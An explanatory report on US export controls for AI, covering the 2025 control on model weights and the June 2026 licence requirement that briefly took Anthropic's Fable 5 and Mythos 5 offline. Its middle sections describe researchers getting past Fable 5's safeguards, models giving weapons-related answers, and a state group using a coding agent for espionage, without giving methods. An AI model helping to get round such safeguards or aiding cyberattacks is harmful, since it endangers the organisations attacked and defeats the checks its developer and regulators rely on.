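# Export restrictions on AI models and the limits of controlling only the newest ones

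## What does it mean to restrict the export of an AI model?

An export restriction on an AI model is a legal rule that requires the model's developer to get a government licence before foreigners may receive or use the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how the United States came to impose such restrictions. From October 2022, the government tightened its controls on the advanced chips that train AI models. In January 2025 it published a rule on the files that contain the models, and in June 2026 it ordered one American developer, Anthropic, to seek a licence before any foreigner used its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In November 2026 it added a rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent in third countries. China, the other country whose companies build models of this class, has its own export controls and could apply them to future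 Chinese models.

### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes weights as encoding the system's knowledge and guiding how it turns an input into a response. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive, but running the model takes a cluster of specialised chips with enough memory to hold the whole file at once.

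The developer of a closed model keeps the file private. Users send requests over the internet to computers run by the developer or a partner cloud company, and get answers back. The developer can therefore see which account asks for what, refuse a request, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with the hardware can run or alter it without the developer's involvement. Users can remove the safeguards (the training and filters that stop the model from helping with harmful tasks), and the developer cannot recall the file.

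The OECD points out that AI models can be released with different degrees of openness. A company may publish the program that runs a model but keep the weights private, or share the weights only with people who accept a licence. The weights matter most for export control because the other parts are of little use without them.

Woodward and Rogoyski use "frontier model" to mean the largest and most capable systems at the time of writing, a group that changes fast. They cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company network as the best one from eighteen months earlier. A rule for "frontier models" will therefore cover a different set of models each year. A rule that names particular models, or sets a fixed level of ability, will soon apply to models that are no longer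 at the frontier.

### Licences and letters

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers most export controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover most commercial goods, software and technology, and some military items. Many items on their control list are "dual-use", meaning they have both civil and military applications. Weapons proper fall under separate State Department rules.

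A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to a BIS guide that the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual reproduces. The International Trade Administration gives the example of an American maker of infrared equipment that got permission to sell one level of its technology to Country A, but only a less sophisticated level to Country B. A licence requirement is therefore not in itself a ban, and its effect depends largely on how BIS judges applications, which BIS can change without changing the requirement. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China.

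The legal meaning of "export" is wider than the everyday one. It includes any transmission out of the country, by any means, including email. It also includes the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer in California who shows a visiting colleague from abroad the plans of a controlled machine has legally exported them to the colleague's home country. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from an American physics laboratory, counts conversation and hands-on training as releases too. Permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, as BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains, and so is research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. Foreign nationals make up a substantial share of AI companies' technical staff, so a control on a model can bar some of the people who built it from working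 on it.

BIS can restrict exports more quickly by sending a company an is-informed letter than by drafting a public rule. The letter tells the company that named exports now require a licence, even if the items are on no control list. In 2022, for example, BIS sent such letters to chip companies ahead of the October rule that placed new licence requirements on chip exports to China. Under a rule from BIS (2008), a company that receives a letter may not complete a shipment already on its way until it has the licence. Letters can also treat competitors unevenly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) quotes a lawyer who complained that a rival selling the same product may not have received one.

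### Four things a state can restrict

"Controlling AI exports" can refer to any of four objects, and they differ a good deal in how far a border helps.

| Object | What crosses the border | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware: the chips and the servers that contain them | The seller, the carrier, customs officers |
| Rented computing power | Data and instructions one way, results the other; the chips stay where they are | The operator of the data centre |
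| The weights file | A copy of the file, over a network or on a drive | The developer, until the first copy gets out |
| Use of a running model | Questions and answers | The developer or its cloud partner, account by account |

Chips are the most familiar case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to export advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to supply them to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operated. Chip controls affect models indirectly, by limiting how much training a country's companies can do and how many users they can serve afterwards. They do not affect a model that already exists and runs on hardware already in place.

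These controls stopped Chinese companies from importing the chips but not from renting them by the hour in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so exports nothing. The rule of November 2026 reverses that position by controlling the hardware. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from the embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the duty continues after the sale, so an operator in, say, Malaysia that later takes on such customers needs authorisation for the change of use. BIS may not have the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote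 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier lobbied for a bill to give it authority over remote access, and Congress has not passed it.

The weights are the model itself, so a foreign government or gang that obtains them has everything needed to run it except the hardware. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that it can then use the model with no one watching, modify it, or study it to build a competitor. A restriction on exporting weights works only if they never leak, because a leaked file can be copied without limit. The January 2025 rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list as ECCN 4E091. BIS never enforced that entry and removed it in the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States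 now has a published control on renting out the chips but no list entry for the weights trained on them.

A foreigner who uses a running model receives its answers but no part of the model itself, and the answers may be all the user wanted. Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with plain questions, using no tricks to get around the safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so their accuracy is unproven, but the law restricts the information itself, whether or not a machine composed it.

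It is much less clear that access alone is an export. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, cite three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The software industry has relied on these opinions for the view that using a program remotely, with no transfer of code or technology, is not an export. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic took the opposite position. Restricting access is also difficult in practice. A developer can close an account in seconds but often cannot tell who is using it, because users can disguise their location and have a strong incentive to misstate their nationality. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

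### Two aims

Governments restrict AI exports to keep dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, away from criminals and other small groups, and to slow down a rival state, in practice China. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described the January 2025 rule as a way to keep advanced AI from malicious actors. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* described the December 2024 chip rules as a way to delay China's development of advanced AI. Politicians tend to combine the two aims. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the November rule in one sentence for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and for protecting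 America's lead in the AI race.

Conflating them hides the fact that a measure can do well on one count and badly on the other. For example, a state that wants its companies to train frontier models and serve millions of users needs enormous computing power, so a chip shortage hurts it. A criminal group needs very little. In the National Cyber Security Centre's tests, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about £65. The November rule deliberately leaves such users alone, since it applies only above a threshold and only to companies from particular countries. Export law sorts people by nationality and location, which is a sensible way to identify a rival state's companies but works poorly for extortionists, who may not be foreign.

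Cutting foreigners off from a running closed model has roughly the opposite effect. A small group abroad with no data centre depends on somebody else's service, so it loses its best tool. A state with its own AI companies, such as China, can fall back on their models. But that state's hackers may still find the foreign model useful. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski give an estimate that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

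Time also counts differently. Suppose a closed model learns in January to write working attack code, the government restricts it at once, and an open-weight model reaches the same level in July. Against criminals the restriction is finished in July. Anyone who wants that ability can download it, and the gain is six months in which defenders could repair their software. Against a rival state the sum comes out otherwise: by July the best closed models have moved on, the rival still trails by half a year, and an official who cares about the lead can call that success. (Whether the restriction earned it is another matter. The rival might have trailed by half a year anyway, unless its engineers needed the restricted model, for instance to train their own model on its answers.)

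The July in this example is plausible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. For cyber abilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, estimates the lag at four to seven months. In export law, the general problem is called foreign availability. The EAR allow BIS to lift or loosen a control when buyers can get a comparable item from a foreign source. But BIS applies those provisions to one item at a time, and their drafters did not have in mind a foreign model that can generate controlled information in many fields. What does a restriction on the newest closed models achieve if people can still get the same abilities through older models, downloadable ones, copies, or chips they were not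 supposed to have?

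## What did the first US rule on model weights cover?

US officials had already encountered this difficulty when they wrote the first American control on model weights, and the rule partly addressed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule deals mostly with chips. Its shorter part on weights created the control-list entry ECCN 4E091, which required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to any other country. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

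BIS wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of such models, and to build protections, before copies spread worldwide. It did not expect to prevent that spread for ever. The chip quotas were also meant to delay. BIS estimated that its limits on approved data-centre companies outside a group of close allies would keep those companies about twelve months behind the computing clusters needed for the most advanced models.

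### Which models, and for whom

The entry covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about four months to do that many if they never idled. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this was roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models at the time. BIS was therefore writing mainly for models that companies had yet to train. Its experts expected these models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

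A developer needed a licence to export weights to any destination, but BIS made an exception for 18 countries, among them Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could receive weights there without a licence. If they kept the weights in a sufficiently secure building, they could also take them to most other countries, but not to China or other places under a US arms embargo. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archived copy of the regulation, includes the security conditions. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. It had to turn away staff who had worked for the government or armed forces of an embargoed country. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system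 with a fifteen-minute response.

Companies from anywhere else faced a presumption of refusal. These included firms from Brazil, India and Poland, which is a NATO member and one of several EU countries missing from the list. BIS defended the strictness by pointing out that if controls failed even once, a terrorist organisation could get the weights and might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

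The rule was milder than it sounds in two ways. Regular employees of American companies, and of companies from the 18 countries, could work with the weights without a deemed-export licence, so a laboratory would not have had to take its foreign engineers off that work. BIS also placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet. Under this rule, a customer in Brazil, or even in China, could keep using an American model if the developer allowed it.

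The entry would probably have stopped few sales, since BIS itself believed that developers of the best closed models kept the weights to themselves. It would mostly have governed where American developers and their cloud partners could keep copies for serving foreign customers, and how well they guarded them. Because thieves would ignore a licence requirement, the useful part against theft was the list of security conditions, which did not bind a developer that kept everything in the United States.

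### Models made abroad or on rented computers

The United States uses foreign direct product rules to claim authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. BIS wrote a new one for weights, which treated a data centre as a factory and its chips as the machinery. If the chips fell under US export law, so did any closed model above the threshold that was trained on them. A French company that trained such a model in France, on chips of American design, would have needed US permission to give the weights to an Indian customer. BIS argued that the danger is the same wherever the training happens. That seems right, but it is hard to see how BIS would have learned of the transfer, since a file sent from Paris to Mumbai does not pass through American customs.

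BIS also addressed foreign companies that rent computers in America. If a Brazilian company trains a model above the threshold in a Virginia data centre and then downloads it, the download is an export, even though the company made the model itself. BIS added this case to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that an exporter must look into before going ahead. A cloud provider that helped train such a model for a company from outside the favoured countries ran a substantial risk of aiding a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

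The red flag did not forbid the training, but BIS set a stricter condition for data-centre operators that wanted approved status, which let them buy chips in bulk. They could not train a model above the threshold for a company from outside the favoured countries unless BIS authorised it.

### What BIS left out

BIS excluded all published weights, however large the model, because the EAR do not apply to published software and technology, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. Somewhat oddly, a developer would have needed a licence to send one copy of a large closed model to one company in Brazil, and would probably not have got it, but could have put the same file on a public website for anyone to download without a licence.

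Some closed models start out as open ones. A hospital group might download an open-weight model, train it further on its own records, and keep the result private. If the original was large, the total could pass 10²⁶ operations and bring the hospital's version under the entry. BIS exempted such models as long as the extra training stayed below a limit, which was the higher of two figures: 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model. (ArentFox Schiff's lawyers give the fixed figure as 2.5 × 10²⁵; BIS's own explanation of the rule has 2 × 10²⁵.)

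BIS also exempted closed models that its summary described as "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The note attached to the control-list entry bases the exemption on training operations instead. It covers any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). To use the exemption, a company would identify the open model that scored best, estimate how many operations it would take to equal that model, and compare the estimate with its own training run. It could do this itself, perhaps relying on an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI) and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

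These two descriptions can give different results. An unusually efficient developer might beat the best open model with fewer operations than the estimate, and the note would still exempt its model. An inefficient developer might need a licence for a model weaker than the open one. It is also unclear whose training methods the estimate should be based on, since BIS believed that closed developers had private methods for getting more out of the same computation.

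To see how the exclusions work, suppose that training the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that anyone else would need the same number to match it.

| Model | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 8 × 10²⁵ operations | No | Below 10²⁶ |
| Closed, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | No | Fewer operations than it takes to match the best open model |
| Closed, 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Above both figures |
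| The best open model itself | No | Published |
| The open model plus 6 × 10²⁵ operations of private training | No | Within the allowance, here 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The open model plus 10²⁶ operations of private training | Yes | Beyond the allowance, and above 3 × 10²⁶ in total |

So 10²⁶ was only a minimum. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers note that the scale could "float upwards" as developers published stronger models. In the example above, it triples without BIS having to amend the rule.

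The control on a closed model lapsed once an equal open model existed. BIS reasoned that if anyone can download the best open model, people who want to do harm have "no incentive to divert" a weaker closed one. It applied similar reasoning to models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Copies of those were already in data centres around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control "would be ineffective". BIS expected increasingly powerful models to keep appearing abroad.

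The note's "no incentive" argument, however, did not account for closed models that are better than open ones at one dangerous task. Benchmarks of general ability average over many subjects, so a closed model could score below the best open model overall and still be better at planning the synthesis of a toxin, for example. Someone who wanted a toxin would then have good reason to steal the closed model.

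By BIS's assessment, the best closed models in January 2025 were ahead of any model one could download. *The Open Weight Paradox* therefore goes too far for that date when it calls the whole control "largely symbolic" because of these exemptions. How soon that description would have become true depends on how quickly open models caught up.

### Why open weights stayed free

At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computation and partly because the closed companies kept their best methods secret. It also thought that open weights did a lot of good. Small research groups could use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could use them to build things the leading developers lacked the expertise to build, such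 as translation apps. Governments and outside researchers could inspect the models for risks. With a closed model, all these people would first need an agreement with the developer.

BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and said the government would keep watching open models and consider what to do if the risks grew. It did not specify a level of ability at which it would act.

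This reasoning depends heavily on the gap between open and closed models, which can change. As open models caught up, the exemption for weaker closed models would have lifted controls on more and more closed models. The case for leaving open weights uncontrolled would have weakened at the same time, because open models would have become more dangerous. BIS had a procedure for lifting controls on closed models but had only promised to monitor open ones.

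### Training compute as a measure of danger

The rule used training compute to judge what a model might be able to do because BIS considered it a "reasonable proxy" for performance. BIS cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of training data and the computation spent. It also reported general agreement that, for a fixed design, more computation goes with better performance. Developers set a budget of operations before they start training, so a company would know months ahead whether its model would need a licence, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge and said it would consider them.

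The condition "for a fixed design" is a problem because the leading developers have since found other ways to improve their models. One is reasoning at run time, in which the model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. This uses more computation on each question, but none of it counts as training. Developers also train models further after the main run, for instance by rewarding them for correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. BIS counted this further training towards the threshold, but a fairly small amount of it can make a large difference that the count does not reflect.

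OpenAI's models of 2025 show the problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, found that GPT-5, released in August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. GPT-5 was the stronger of the two. If the threshold had happened to lie between them, BIS would have demanded a licence for the weights of the weaker model and let the stronger one go. (The "probably" is there because OpenAI does not publish these figures and Epoch has to estimate them.)

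Training compute is still a useful measure, despite the example of one pair of models from one company. Training a frontier model from scratch still takes many chips, so a compute threshold can separate the few companies at the frontier from everyone else and spare small firms the paperwork. Compute is much worse for ranking those few companies' models against each other, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. A threshold also doesn't pick out specialised models, which need not take 10²⁶ operations to train. One of BIS's own examples of danger was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts design and produce weapons.

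### How the control ended

No developer ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind and replace it. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department said that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies.

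The public dispute had been about chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD warned that the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on America for AI. The European Commission complained that it put dozens of countries in a second tier. None of them, in that report, objected to the control on weights. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) notes. The weight control seems to have been dropped because it was in the same document as the chip quotas. No one seems to have argued publicly that it was failing, and it had not yet been tested.

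The rule was not legally rescinded in May 2025, although press reports at the time, including one from ABC News, said it was. Its text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In August 2026 the government's online code still carried the licence exception for model weights, under eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips formally ended the earlier rule and removed ECCN 4E091. BIS released the November rule on 16 November, to take effect on publication, which was scheduled for 19 November according to National Law Review.

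BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091, its control on model weights, so there is no evidence about whether it would have worked. Nobody had to apply for a licence, so there are no refusals to count, no foreign companies that had to use a downloadable model instead, and no before-and-after comparison of how well data centres abroad protected weights. People who cite the rule as proof that weight controls fail, and people who say its repeal let dangerous models out, are both guessing. Even 18 months of enforcement might have shown little, because few developers were sending their best weights abroad.

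ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the entry covered only model weights, and Anthropic was offering foreign users the models' answers over the internet.

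## What happened when the US restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Ten days before the Trump administration restricted the two models, the president issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models before release. Developers could give officials access up to 30 days early and agree with them on "trusted partners" who would get the model ahead of everyone else (S&P Global, 2026). The agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing AI models' cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

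Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the company's strongest models for defensive security work. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards limited what it would discuss in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that Anthropic had warned it could do serious damage without them.

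### The shutdown of 12 June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times when it planned to release Fable 5, and nobody objected. On the Thursday evening after the release, Amazon called senior officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers. At least five other companies also called officials.

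An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Both accounts may be true, but they give very different impressions of how much chance the company had to respond.

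At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes from the letter. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. It faced criminal and civil penalties for providing them without one. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

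Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic cut them off because the letter took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It was already blocking users in adversary countries, but a user's location doesn't distinguish a German engineer in Chicago from her American colleague.

Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that they might break the rule if an internal tool automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. In that case, the developer may see only the business's account, not the person who typed the question. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out that Anthropic also had to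 keep the models from its own foreign staff, including some of the people who created and maintain them.

With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports, as banks do, or required corporate customers to vouch for their staff. The restriction ended before anyone had built such a system.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful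 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He did not change the restriction on Fable 5.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the more dangerous product, because it had few customers and officials could check them one by one. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The government could make a restriction work once it had a list of names, but it had not managed to do so with a rule about nationality.

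Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about eighteen days after the shutdown. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

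The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about new ways around those safeguards, and computing power for official research. Some of this continued work already under way between the two. No published rule required the government to approve Fable 5, but ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

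Sources disagree about what remained restricted for Mythos 5. National Law Review wrote in July that the model "remains limited to approved U.S. institutions", and S&P Global wrote that the agency had "partially reversed" the restriction. Anthropic, however, said on 30 June that the government had lifted the export controls on both models. In the same post, it said it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

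| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public, outside the countries Anthropic blocked | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Listed American institutions and their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The general public again | A set of American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

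The disagreement comes from treating a licence requirement and a limited release as the same thing. Mythos 5 was never on general sale, even after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic's post is the best first-hand evidence, since Commerce published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register. On that evidence, neither model has needed a licence under the June letters since 30 June. The government still had an informal say over who got Mythos 5, because Anthropic was clearing the wider release with the government. Anthropic's 1 July update did not change this, although its one-line announcement that access "is now restored" could suggest that every earlier user had it back.

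### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown lawyers writing on Mondaq. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for particular exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter mentioned this risk. Lutnick did not explain what facts made the risk unacceptable.

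According to the Mayer Brown lawyers, the letter extended export law in several new ways. The January 2025 rule had covered model weights, whereas Lutnick restricted "the Mythos or Fable models" themselves. Under the EAR, a model counts as controlled technology only if it is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The plans for a controlled machine qualify, for example, because a manufacturer needs them to make the machine. Lutnick did not name any item that Fable 5 is needed to develop, produce or use.

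Lutnick also treated using a running model as a release of it. Export controls traditionally rest on the assumption that something moves from one country to another, as Tech Policy Press notes, but the leading American models typically run on servers in the United States. His position contradicted BIS's opinions on remote use of software, which BIS had not withdrawn when he wrote to Anthropic.

The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. The wider scope may have a practical reason, since an intelligence officer in Beijing could use a front company in Singapore instead of a Chinese account. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they call a worldwide requirement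 on those grounds unprecedented.

The two provisions also seem to have different procedures. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies a technology as "emerging". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered at a hearing in July, when he confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters do not need one. That may be right for letters under the EAR, but it is less clear that a letter lets the department skip steps that Congress wrote into section 4817.

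Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But the government lifted the controls within weeks, so the judge may have nothing left to decide. BIS could then use the same reading of the law again without a court having ruled on whether it is correct.

### The disputed reasons

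The administration blamed the restriction on the bypass and Anthropic's reaction to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the restriction would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official spoke of "recklessness". When a congresswoman asked Kessler about a reported call from Amazon's chief executive to the White House, he would not confirm it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

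Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also argued that no developer could release anything if the government withdrew a model over every narrow gap in its safeguards.

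After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, had found the same flaws. It also disclosed something it had not mentioned on 12 June: in one case, Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

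These are a company's tests of its own product, published while it had a great deal of money at stake, but they have some outside support. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the work as ordinary defensive security that any capable model should be able to do, and denied that it was a real bypass. The researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and she said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that they found no new ones in real software.

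Moussouris is an expert on this subject, but Anthropic chose her, and by her own account she was apparently the only outsider to have read the report. She also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get past the safeguards and that their output could serve as a starting point for attack code. Whether this was a "bypass" therefore depends partly on the definition. Fable 5 refused a request, the researchers got the result another way, and Anthropic calls that a minor bypass.

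Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they said other models, closed and open, could reproduce the results. They also pointed out that the government had not restricted Daybreak, a comparable OpenAI product. Most of the signers cannot have read the report, so their letter is better evidence about the other models, which they use every day, than about what Amazon found.

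An official told Axios that the US restricted these models because other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This conflicts with Anthropic's tests less than it seems to, because the company itself claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If so, only the safeguards keep a Fable 5 user from those abilities, and the dispute is about whether Amazon's technique unlocked them or only gave access to what weaker models can also do.

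Amazon's experiment could not fully settle that, because strong and weak models both succeed on easy flaws, so its results are little guide to how the technique would do on hard ones. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the British and American governments, had not produced a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. It expects that someone will eventually find one. A cautious official could reasonably have asked for a pause while engineers checked how far this technique went. But the public evidence does not support the stronger claim that Fable 5 was already providing Mythos-level attacks.

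The government's own testers seem to have been unalarmed. Anthropic writes that researchers at CAISI examined the safeguards as they were before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". (This is Anthropic's report of their view.)

The administration may also have had other motives. Semafor reports that it was worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecoms company. That would help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 at all, because a way past Fable 5's safeguards is a weak reason to withdraw a model that has fewer safeguards and that only chosen partners can use.

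Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute over the company's attempt to stop the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March a court blocked parts of the government's action. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind these restrictions. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the true cause may never become public. The timing makes Amazon's report the most likely trigger, but it doesn't show whether officials would have treated a company they trusted the same way.

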